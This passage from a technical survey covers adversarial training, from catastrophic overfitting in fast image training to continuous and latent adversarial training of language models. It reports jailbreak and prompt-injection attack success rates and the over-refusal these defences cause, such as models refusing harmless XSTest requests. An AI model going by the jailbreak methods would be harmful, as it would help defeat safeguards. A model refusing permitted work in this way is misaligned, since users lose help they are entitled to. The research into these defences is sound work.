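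If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping in all cases, a step of 7/255 from the clean image gave 45.4% robust accuracy, which nearly matched the 45.6% with the random start and was well above the 36.4% with a full step of 8/255.

The random start raised the largest radius at which one-step training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Robust accuracy can also collapse with longer training. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it.

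### Gradient alignment

To measure how far the loss is from linear, the case in which FGSM is exact, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the box:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\,\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Alignment equals 1 when the loss is linear inside the box. In the run described above, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that robustness collapsed.

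They also produced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. On a clean image, nearly all of this filter's ReLUs were off, but a little random noise switched about half of them on. Suppose the filter covers 100 equally weighted patches, and one ReLU is on for the clean image, while that one and 49 others are on after noise is added. The cosine between the two gradients is then $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. Setting the filter to zero raised the network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

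The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of $\lambda(1-\cos)$ to the training loss, with the cosine computed at one random point per image. *SORA* (2026), which proposes second-order attacks for fast training, gives the recommended $\lambda$ as 0.2. One-step training with this penalty did not collapse at any radius up to 16/255, at 24/255 or 32/255, or in runs of 200 epochs. Two-step PGD collapsed at large radii without the penalty but not with it, so a second step alone is not guaranteed to prevent collapse.

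The penalty slows training because it requires differentiating through an input gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown compared with FGSM training. Some of their ImageNet results don't fit their explanation. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, although they did not have the resources to repeat the runs.

### Cheaper remedies and newer explanations

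The aim of later work is mostly to get the same stability with less computation. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first simplified GradAlign by aligning the class scores instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then found they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the image before the attack. N-FGSM, a related method, uses stronger noise than the random start and doesn't clip the result back into the box. FGSM-PGI, by Jia and colleagues, starts each search from the perturbation found for the same image in an earlier epoch, which spreads a multi-step search across epochs.

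You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using one network design and AutoAttack.

| Search used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from a random start | 84.3% | 43.3% | 0.86 h |
| One step with GradAlign | 82.9% | 45.8% | 3.02 h |
| One step with N-FGSM | 81.2% | 45.2% | 0.58 h |
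| One step with FGSM-PGI | 81.5% | 48.4% | 0.89 h |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.5% | 48.3% | 2.34 h |

In this comparison GradAlign took longer than the PGD training it was supposed to replace and was less robust. FGSM-PGI matched PGD in well under half the time. The exact hours are only a rough guide, since N-FGSM took hardly longer than training without any attack (0.57 hours), although it needs an extra backward pass. You and Lee also kept the checkpoint from each method that did best on validation images, so the table would not show a collapse late in a run.

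The results also show that which method ranks higher can depend on the final attack. Guided adversarial training, another one-step method, had 54.8% accuracy under 10-step PGD, against 53.0% for the PGD-trained network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 48.0%, lower than the PGD-trained network's.

Researchers still do not agree on what triggers the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that successful runs recover from it rather than avoid it. Its experiments used plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. Robustness returned each time, while a run with random starts but without the switches to PGD failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This is consistent with the idea of a shorter step if the random start sometimes lands where the loss surface has not yet become curved and the search can still find a useful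 direction.

Two papers explain the collapse differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats it as a kind of backdoor, meaning a pattern planted in training images that a network learns to answer with a fixed response. Here the attack itself supplies the pattern, which makes this explanation similar to label leaking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that does not show in the training loss. The one-pixel example makes that plausible, since a loss measured only at the end of the FGSM step does not cover the points along the way.

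### Measuring whether the search has converged

All these methods depend on a search that may be good one epoch and bad the next, so it would help to have a cheap measure of its quality. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let $\delta$ be the perturbation the search returned and $g$ the input gradient there. FOSC is the largest further gain that a linear estimate predicts for a move to any other point of the box:

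$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon} (\delta'-\delta)\cdot g$$

The term $-\delta\cdot g$ doesn't depend on $\delta'$, so only $\delta'\cdot g$ has to be maximised. The argument behind the sign step gives its maximum, $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, at the corner $\delta'=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Therefore

$$c(\delta) = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta\cdot g = \sum_i \big(\epsilon|g_i| - \delta_i g_i\big)$$

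No term of the sum can be negative, because no $\delta_i$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in size. The total is zero only if every pixel either has a zero gradient or already sits at the edge its gradient points towards. (If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the formula overstates the possible gain for pixels that are already black or white.)

In the two-pixel example from the beginning, the clean image has a FOSC of 0.15. The successful PGD run starts at 0.06 and reaches 0.01 after three steps, when its loss is 0.74, compared with a true maximum of 0.75. But the run that got stuck at a loss of 0.65 ends with a FOSC of exactly zero. A FOSC of zero means that PGD can't increase the loss any further to first order, and the point may still be a poor local maximum, a saddle point or even a minimum.

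If the loss were concave in the box, the linear estimate would never fall below the true loss. The loss at $\delta$ would then be at most the FOSC value $c(\delta)$ below the maximum, so a value of zero would prove that the search had found the maximum.

FOSC also depends on the size of the gradient. Where the hinge loss is flat, or a saturated softmax has reduced the gradient to zero, FOSC is zero before the search takes a step, so a network with masked gradients would get a perfect score.

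Within those limits, FOSC seems useful for ordinary PGD training. Wang and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and sorted the perturbed images into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy. They then trained networks with 20-step PGD, varying the step size between networks. Steps of $\epsilon/2$ and $\epsilon/4$ gave the most robust networks and FOSC values closest to zero, while the training loss distributions were almost identical across step sizes.

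Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40, at a step size of $\epsilon/6$, made little difference to robustness. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the whole box.

### Weak searches early, strong searches late

Wang and colleagues found that FOSC was lowest at the start of training and rose later, as the network became harder to attack. They suspected that fitting well-converged adversarial examples too early did harm. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, PGD converged better in the later epochs and the final network was more robust.

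The replacement experiment is better evidence than the FOSC values, which could be low early on simply because a barely trained network has small gradients. High gradient alignment also helps explain why FGSM is safe at that stage. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 in a deep network before training, and proved that it can't fall below 0.5 in very wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights.

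From this Wang and colleagues built a schedule. PGD stops working on an image as soon as its FOSC falls to a threshold, and at epoch $t$ the threshold is

$$c_t = \max\big(c_{\max} - t\,c_{\max}/T',\; 0\big)$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments use a $c_{\max}$ of 0.5 and set $T'$ to 100 of the 120 epochs. At epoch 50, the search can therefore stop at a FOSC of 0.25, and for the last 20 epochs it runs the full ten steps on practically every image. The table compares this with standard PGD training. The last column shows results for a 30-step attack on the margin.

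| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | standard | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| 8 layers | schedule | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| WideResNet | standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | schedule | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The schedule gains 2.4 and 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.9 and 0.5 under the margin attack, so much of the improvement may be specific to attacks that use cross-entropy. An earlier curriculum only raised the number of PGD steps during training. Under the margin attack, it did no better than standard training on the small network (35.8%) and clearly worse on the WideResNet (42.3%), so starting with a weak search is evidently not enough to improve robustness.

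Their convergence theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave within the box, with curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction. A search with a FOSC of at most $c$ then ends within $\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of the unique maximum. If the parameter gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance in the input, the gradient used for the update is wrong by at most $M\sqrt{c/\mu}$. This bound depends on the concavity assumption, which rules out the separate maxima that make PGD unreliable.

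The more dependable benefit of starting with a weak search is shorter training. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) steadily raises the number of PGD steps during training and shrinks the step size in proportion, so the search can always travel the same total distance. Going from 2 steps to 10, for example, would average 6 per batch. The paper reports similar or slightly better robustness in a third to a half of the usual time.

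### Robust overfitting

Training with a strong search until the last epoch can produce a worse model than stopping early. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further PGD training lowers the loss on perturbed training images but raises it on perturbed test images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 128/255, stopping early reduced the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

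This is robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual, and it happens even when a multi-step search still finds high losses. What the network has learned about the balls around its training images doesn't carry over to the balls around new ones. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting, but robustness still slipped slightly after 30 epochs. The networks that Robey and colleagues trained against the margin hardly declined at all, so the attacker's loss may play some part.

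We can't expect a better inner search to fix this. Even an exact solver would find the worst case only on the training images, while the min-max formula averages over the whole distribution of images.

Robust overfitting also casts doubt on older comparisons between training methods. Rice and colleagues found that, with early stopping, the original PGD training matched the best methods of the time. A method that appears to beat PGD by two or three points may therefore just have overfit less, and the same could be true of the FOSC schedule.

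### Bounding the loss

Instead of improving the search, You and Lee change what training does with its result. Let $f$ be the class scores of the clean image, $f'$ those of the perturbed image, $p$ the clean class probabilities and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Their training loss is

$$L(f) + (f'-f)\cdot(p-e_y) + \tfrac14\|f'-f\|^2$$

The first two terms are the linear approximation of cross-entropy as a function of the scores, using its gradient $p-e_y$. The last term bounds the contribution of curvature. The second derivative of cross-entropy along a unit vector $v$ is the variance of $v$'s entries under the class probabilities $p$. Two entries of a unit vector differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so this variance is at most $(\sqrt2)^2/4=1/2$. The second-order Taylor term halves it, which gives the factor 1/4. The formula is therefore never below the cross-entropy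 of the perturbed image.

In a two-class example, the clean scores are (2, 0), the first class is correct, and the attack changes the scores to (0.5, 0.5). The perturbed image then has a cross-entropy of 0.693, while the bound is 0.127 + 0.238 + 0.625 = 0.990. The bound penalises any large change in the scores, including changes that would hardly affect the cross-entropy.

However, this is an upper bound on the loss only at the perturbation the attack found. The inner maximum can be higher, so the bound can't make up for a bad search, as the results show. Under AutoAttack, the bound raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 48.3% to 49.9% for ten-step PGD, and it added 0.1 to 0.3 hours of training. With the ordinary random start, it lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee think this happened because the bound was smoothing the loss around uninformative perturbations.

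### Softening the search

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) aims for networks that withstand most random perturbations, a property called probabilistic robustness, rather than the worst case. Its search mixes gradient steps with random noise and penalizes distance from the image, so it samples from nearby high-loss areas instead of seeking a maximum of the loss. Training then gives less weight to samples with a higher loss.

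Zhang and colleagues prove that, with many samples per image, the weights cancel the effect of the attack completely, so that the weighted gradient converges to that of the average loss under random noise. In practice they draw one sample per image and use weights of $\exp(-\beta L)$, with a suggested $\beta$ of 0.001. A sample with a loss of 10 then gets 99% of the weight of a sample with a loss of zero, so the weighting has little effect and the softer sampling must account for most of the change.

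On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy under the largest random perturbations rose from 77.0% with PGD training to 80.6%, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. The paper calls this decrease nominal, which is hard to accept for a loss of 13 percentage points.

Probabilistic robustness also poorly predicts worst-case robustness. In the same experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM collapsed to 0.01% accuracy under PGD but still withstood 88.9% of random perturbations at the smallest scale tested.

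Adding the nearly uniform weights to FGSM training raised one network's PGD accuracy from 0% to 42.6%, while three other networks stayed at practically zero. A change of about 1% in the weights is unlikely to have prevented the collapse. More likely, the one network avoided it by chance. If so, a remedy for catastrophic overfitting needs to be tested over many runs before anyone can say it works.

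### Replacing the search

Johnson and Rim (2026) omit the inner search in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. For each hidden layer, they take the difference between the ReLUs' outputs and inputs and pass it through the remaining layers with the ReLUs removed. This gives a direction in which the class scores are sensitive. Training adds a random multiple of that direction to the scores and penalises the resulting change in the prediction.

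The directions are related to adversarial examples. The matching directions in the input span only a 7-dimensional subspace of MNIST's 784 dimensions. Removing the component in that subspace from AutoAttack's perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the component in a random 7-dimensional subspace cut it only to 25.4%.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step PGD training and about 13.4 for 3-step training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on MNIST. The radius is a fraction of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, and the trained networks all used a radius of 0.075.

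| Relative radius | No defence | No search | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.075 | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 0.150 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD training at radii up to 0.02, where an undefended network does almost as well and no method could gain much. The larger radii are more informative. At the training radius, their method achieved about four fifths of 40-step PGD's improvement, which is respectable for a method that never computes an input gradient. However, three-step PGD takes about the same time and achieved 94% of the 40-step improvement.

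## Language models and searches over internal representations

PGD needs an input that can change by small amounts. A language model instead receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to swap or insert whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ ways to add just 20 tokens to a request.

A language model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers, and everything after that is differentiable. PGD can therefore search over embeddings, or over the activations of a later layer, and training can use the result as it would a perturbed image. The usual aim is a model that keeps refusing harmful requests when someone disguises them.

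### One training step

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call their version continuous adversarial training (CAT). Let $x$ be a harmful request with embeddings $E(x)$, $h$ a harmful response to it and $s$ a refusal. The inner problem gives every token $i$ its own ball:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \; \log p_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta)$$

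The outer problem also uses ordinary requests $u$ with normal answers $r$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(h\mid E(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(s\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid u)\big]$$

In their setup, a batch contains 56 ordinary requests and 8 harmful ones. A training step

1. takes ten sign steps on the embeddings of each harmful request, making $h$ more likely and keeping each token's perturbation inside its ball;
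2. holds the perturbations fixed and computes the parameter gradient that makes the refusal more likely and the harmful response less likely;
3. adds the gradient that makes the normal answers more likely, then updates the model.

Without the ordinary requests, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. Even with them, early versions stopped answering harmless questions because the term that lowers $p_\theta(h)$ dominated. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switch that term off once it passes a cut-off.

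The attacker and the trainer use different losses here, as they do in BETA-AT. The perturbation $\delta^*$ makes the harmful response as likely as possible, but the training loss also depends on the refusal and may be higher elsewhere in the ball. So Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to this update, even if the search finds a unique exact maximiser of the attacker's loss.

CAT needs only 20 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains on token suffixes. In total, CAT used 234,000 passes and R2D2 used 166 million, partly because CAT also trained for fewer iterations on smaller batches.

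Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024, using a search that Xhonneux and colleagues describe as not aiming at any particular harmful output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with a harmless and a harmful completion and perturbs the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to.

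*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a recipe for LAT that perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 by less than 6 in $\ell_2$ norm, runs 16 PGD steps and then updates the model four times. The search maximises the same loss that training minimises, so unlike CAT this is a true min-max problem. If all four updates reuse the same perturbations, the later ones train against an attack computed for a slightly earlier version of the model.

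### A ball with no other text in it

For the models with seven billion parameters, Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius to between 5% and 7.5% of the average embedding's length. If two embeddings of average length are at right angles to each other, the distance between them is about 141% of that length, or 19 to 28 times the radius. The ball around a token will therefore usually contain no other token, and almost none of the points the search visits correspond to text that anyone could type.

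In a search over internal representations, PGD may find a perturbation that no user could produce, and training then uses some of the model's capacity to resist it. A translation or rewording of a request lies far outside the ball around the original, so even an exact solver would miss it. If training on the ball protects against real prompts, it does so because the model generalises beyond the ball.

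Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove that continuous adversarial training can work in a linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt, a much simpler model than an LLM. Their upper bound on the error under attack falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows.

Part of the reason is that embedding in that model means multiplying by a matrix, whose singular values measure how much it stretches different directions. If the largest is 2, an input change of length 0.5 moves the embedding by at most 1, so a ball of radius 1 covers it. If the smallest is 0.1, the same ball also contains perturbations that would require an input change of length 10. Fu and Wang therefore favour singular values that are neither very large nor very small, and add a penalty on the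 variance of the singular values to CAT. But the inputs in their model are continuous, so the theorem doesn't address the gap between tokens.

### Tests on real prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five small open models, using 40 harmful requests and attacks that produce actual text. A suffix-search attack succeeded on 25% to 87.5% of the requests before training and on 5% to 17.5% afterwards. Fine-tuning one model with a related loss but no perturbations hardly helped, so the search itself matters.

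Results were less consistent against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Its success rate fell from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr-7B, but only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B, and it stayed at 40% on Phi-3-Mini.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between loss under continuous attacks and loss under the suffix attack. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that it comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma. The correlation does not cover rewritten requests.

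A single search step may be enough to get some of this benefit. On Gemma, one-step training cut the suffix attack's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for ten-step training. This result shows no sign of catastrophic overfitting, although this was the only attack run on the one-step model.

As with image defences, a later evaluation was less favourable. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) attacked the released Zephyr model, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 42.5% of requests, compared with 10% in the earlier evaluation.

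Their own method, MixAT, moves the centre of the ball. For half of the training batches, it first rephrases the harmful request with one of 40 strategies, then runs the continuous search around the rephrased version. The table shows their results for Llama3-8B on 40 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a test for excessive refusals, that the model answered.

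| Training | Suffix attack | Rewriting attack | At least one of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT, released model | 0.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| LAT, retrained | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Rephrased requests only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
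| MixAT with some suffixes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

CAT stopped most suffix attacks but did nothing against rewriting, while training on rephrased requests had roughly the opposite effect. Combining the two methods gave much better protection against both kinds of attack. Adding suffixes to the training mix improved protection further but took about eight times as much compute.

The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks against the original Llama3-8B instead of the model being trained, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

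### Search error and coverage error

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways adversarial training can fail. The training can miss the worst perturbation around a prompt, or it can start from prompts that poorly represent what people write. Most work on PGD addresses only the first problem.

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) aims to improve coverage with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing part of a text from what comes after it. Given a harmful response, the model generates prompts that might naturally have led to it. DAT then runs the continuous search around these prompts. The table gives attack success rates on Llama3-8B for 100 harmful behaviours.

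| Training | Suffix attack | Many random variations | Generated natural prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no search | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT looks almost perfect in tests without natural prompts from outside its training set, but does worse when they are included. Training on generated prompts without a search has the opposite weakness, so the continuous search is still useful in DAT. MixAT with suffixes goes from 15% in its own evaluation to 77% here, though the two evaluations also use different requests and judge responses differently.

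DAT's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The natural prompts in the test come from the same method that generated DAT's training prompts, so only DAT was trained on this kind of attack. An independent collection of translations and rewordings would be a fairer test.

Hu and colleagues also set the radius to infinity, so only the number of steps limits the search. This leaves the min-max formula with little meaning. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a continuous attack of unlimited size breaks every model they trained, which is a useful check against gradient masking but also means that a model always fails at the true inner maximum. Training with an infinite radius can therefore only make a model robust to a search of a certain length, and PGD's failure to reach the maximum becomes part of what defines the task.

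### Prompt injection

Continuous searches did worse in a recent test on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injected text and optimised them for five or ten steps during training. They tried three placements for the embeddings, giving six configurations.

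Ordinary training on fixed injected text reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 98.1% to 1.8%. The six continuous versions reduced it to between 2.2% and 7.0%. Ten steps always gave better security than five, but sometimes made the model much less capable. With the embeddings placed between sentences, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%.

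This evidence against continuous training is weaker than it looks, because the comparison uses a fixed set of injections, on which the baseline had almost no room to improve. Chen and colleagues don't report how the continuous versions perform against an attacker who adapts to the model.

They instead search over real text during training, with another language model proposing up to 240 injections per example. After this training, an adaptive attack with 800 attempts succeeded on 29.2% of the test cases, or 12.3% with their new training loss. Text search evidently now takes little enough compute to compete with PGD for this purpose, and it finds adversaries that an attacker could actually send.

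### The cost in refusals

General benchmarks can miss most of the damage from adversarial training. In an evaluation by Dékány and colleagues, CAT lowered Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by only 2.8 points but halved the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that such benchmarks often omit the chat formatting that marks a user's message, so they don't test the setting where the model learned to refuse.

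The continuous search seems to cause much of this over-refusal. Across four models, versions trained only on rephrased requests answered 72% to 94% of the XSTest requests, while versions trained with MixAT, which adds the continuous search, answered 40% to 74%. The rate fell on every model. This is plausible because the model is trained to refuse throughout the ball, and representations of harmless requests with similar wording may lie nearby.

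But searching over real tokens doesn't avoid the problem. The R2D2 model answered only 33.6%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused to tell a story when the request began with "Tell me", yet answered some harmful requests when the user asked politely. It had partly learned to recognise the grammar of the training requests.

DAT doesn't solve the problem either. By the scoring Hu and colleagues use, compliance on XSTest fell from 66% to 46% on Llama3-8B and from 75% to 46% on Qwen2.5-14B. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports better robustness without excessive refusals, using a latent search that needs no prescribed target. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies LAT to personality traits and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the training examples.

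Other recent work does not address these questions. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the continuous attack unchanged and gives harder examples more weight. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent adversarial training (LAT) more efficient, but tests the method only on language models used as classifiers.

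### An adversary that persists between batches

PGD can also search over a model's internal parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 simple pieces, with the aim that each piece does one understandable job. A second network predicts a score from 0 to 1 for how important each piece is for each token. If the predictions are right, switching off any combination of unimportant pieces should leave the output almost unchanged.

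An adversary tests this by choosing how far to switch off each piece. A piece with importance 1 must stay fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength between 0 and 1. PGD searches for the combination of strengths that changes the model's output most, clipping its variables to between 0 and 1 after every step. Training then adjusts the pieces and the importance predictions to reduce that change.

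A new search for every batch would take a lot of compute, so Bushnaq and colleagues use persistent PGD, in which the adversary keeps its variables from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. FGSM-PGI also reuses old perturbations, but applies them to the same image. In persistent PGD, each variable belongs to a position in the batch and is applied to a different text each time, so the adversary has to find combinations that do harm across many texts.

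Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is unprincipled. They say training might trap the adversary in a local optimum, in which case the adversarial loss would be low even if the decomposition were poor. To guard against this, they evaluate with a new adversary for each batch and run it for more steps than in training.

The longer searches find far worse combinations. The table gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

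| Steps in the fresh search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so the output after 160 steps is worse than a uniform guess. A 20-step evaluation was clearly still far from the maximum.

They argue that a good decomposition needn't survive the strongest possible adversary. Suppose 100 inactive parts of a network each add noise of size 0.01 with a random sign. Together they typically shift the output by about 0.1. An adversary that switches off only the negative ones raises the shift to about 0.5, although none of the parts matters individually. The fresh search therefore has to make the same choices for every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in any one of them.

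That restriction also makes it hard to tell whether training trapped the persistent adversary. The divergence was 0.57 under the persistent search at the end of training and 0.93 under the fresh one. But the persistent search could choose separately for each text, and training applied its choices to only a random subset of the matrices at each step. A fresh, long search under exactly the training constraints would show whether the persistent adversary was trapped or only different.
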